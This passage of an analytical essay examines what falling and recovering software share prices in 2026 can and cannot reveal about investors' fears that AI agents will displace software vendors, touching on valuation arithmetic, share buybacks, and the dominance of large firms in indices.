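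The formula also shows how little can be inferred from the fall of early 2026. At least three changes would each reduce a $100 share to about $75:

- Investors expect long-run growth of 3.7 percent instead of 5.
- Investors require a return of 10.3 percent instead of 9, perhaps because interest rates have risen or the shares seem riskier.
- Investors think there is a one in four chance that agents will make the company worthless, and otherwise expect what they expected before.

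A software company's share price can fall because interest rates rise, because investors expect slower growth, or because they see a small chance that AI agents will ruin the company. Only the last necessarily involves agents, and it can lower the price without changing the forecast for the company's most likely future. Comparing software shares with the whole market can remove the effect of interest rates, which affect all companies, but it can't separate slower growth from a small chance of disaster.

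Unlike accounts, share prices reflect what investors expect years ahead, so they could fall long before three-year contracts end and revenue drops. But software shares that had fallen by a quarter recovered within about eight months, which took a rise of a third. The vendors' results did not change enough over that period to justify both prices, so investors were wrong about the industry's future by a wide margin in February, in October, or both.

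Companies also affect these figures by reducing their number of shares. Salesforce's profit fell 2.5 percent in the latest quarter, but its earnings per share rose 13 percent because it had about 14 percent fewer shares than a year earlier. HubSpot spent nearly $1 billion in the first nine months of 2026 buying back its own shares, a practice that supports share prices without adding customers.

The biggest limitation of the share price evidence is that stock exchanges list few companies that make only one narrow tool, and large companies dominate most indices of software shares. The February sell-off therefore mainly reflected investors' views of large vendors, which the popular claim regards as safe, and the autumn recovery did not show that niche vendors had survived. Constellation Software is one of the few listed owners of niche products, but it deliberately buys those that customers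 would find hardest to give up, so it may not be representative.
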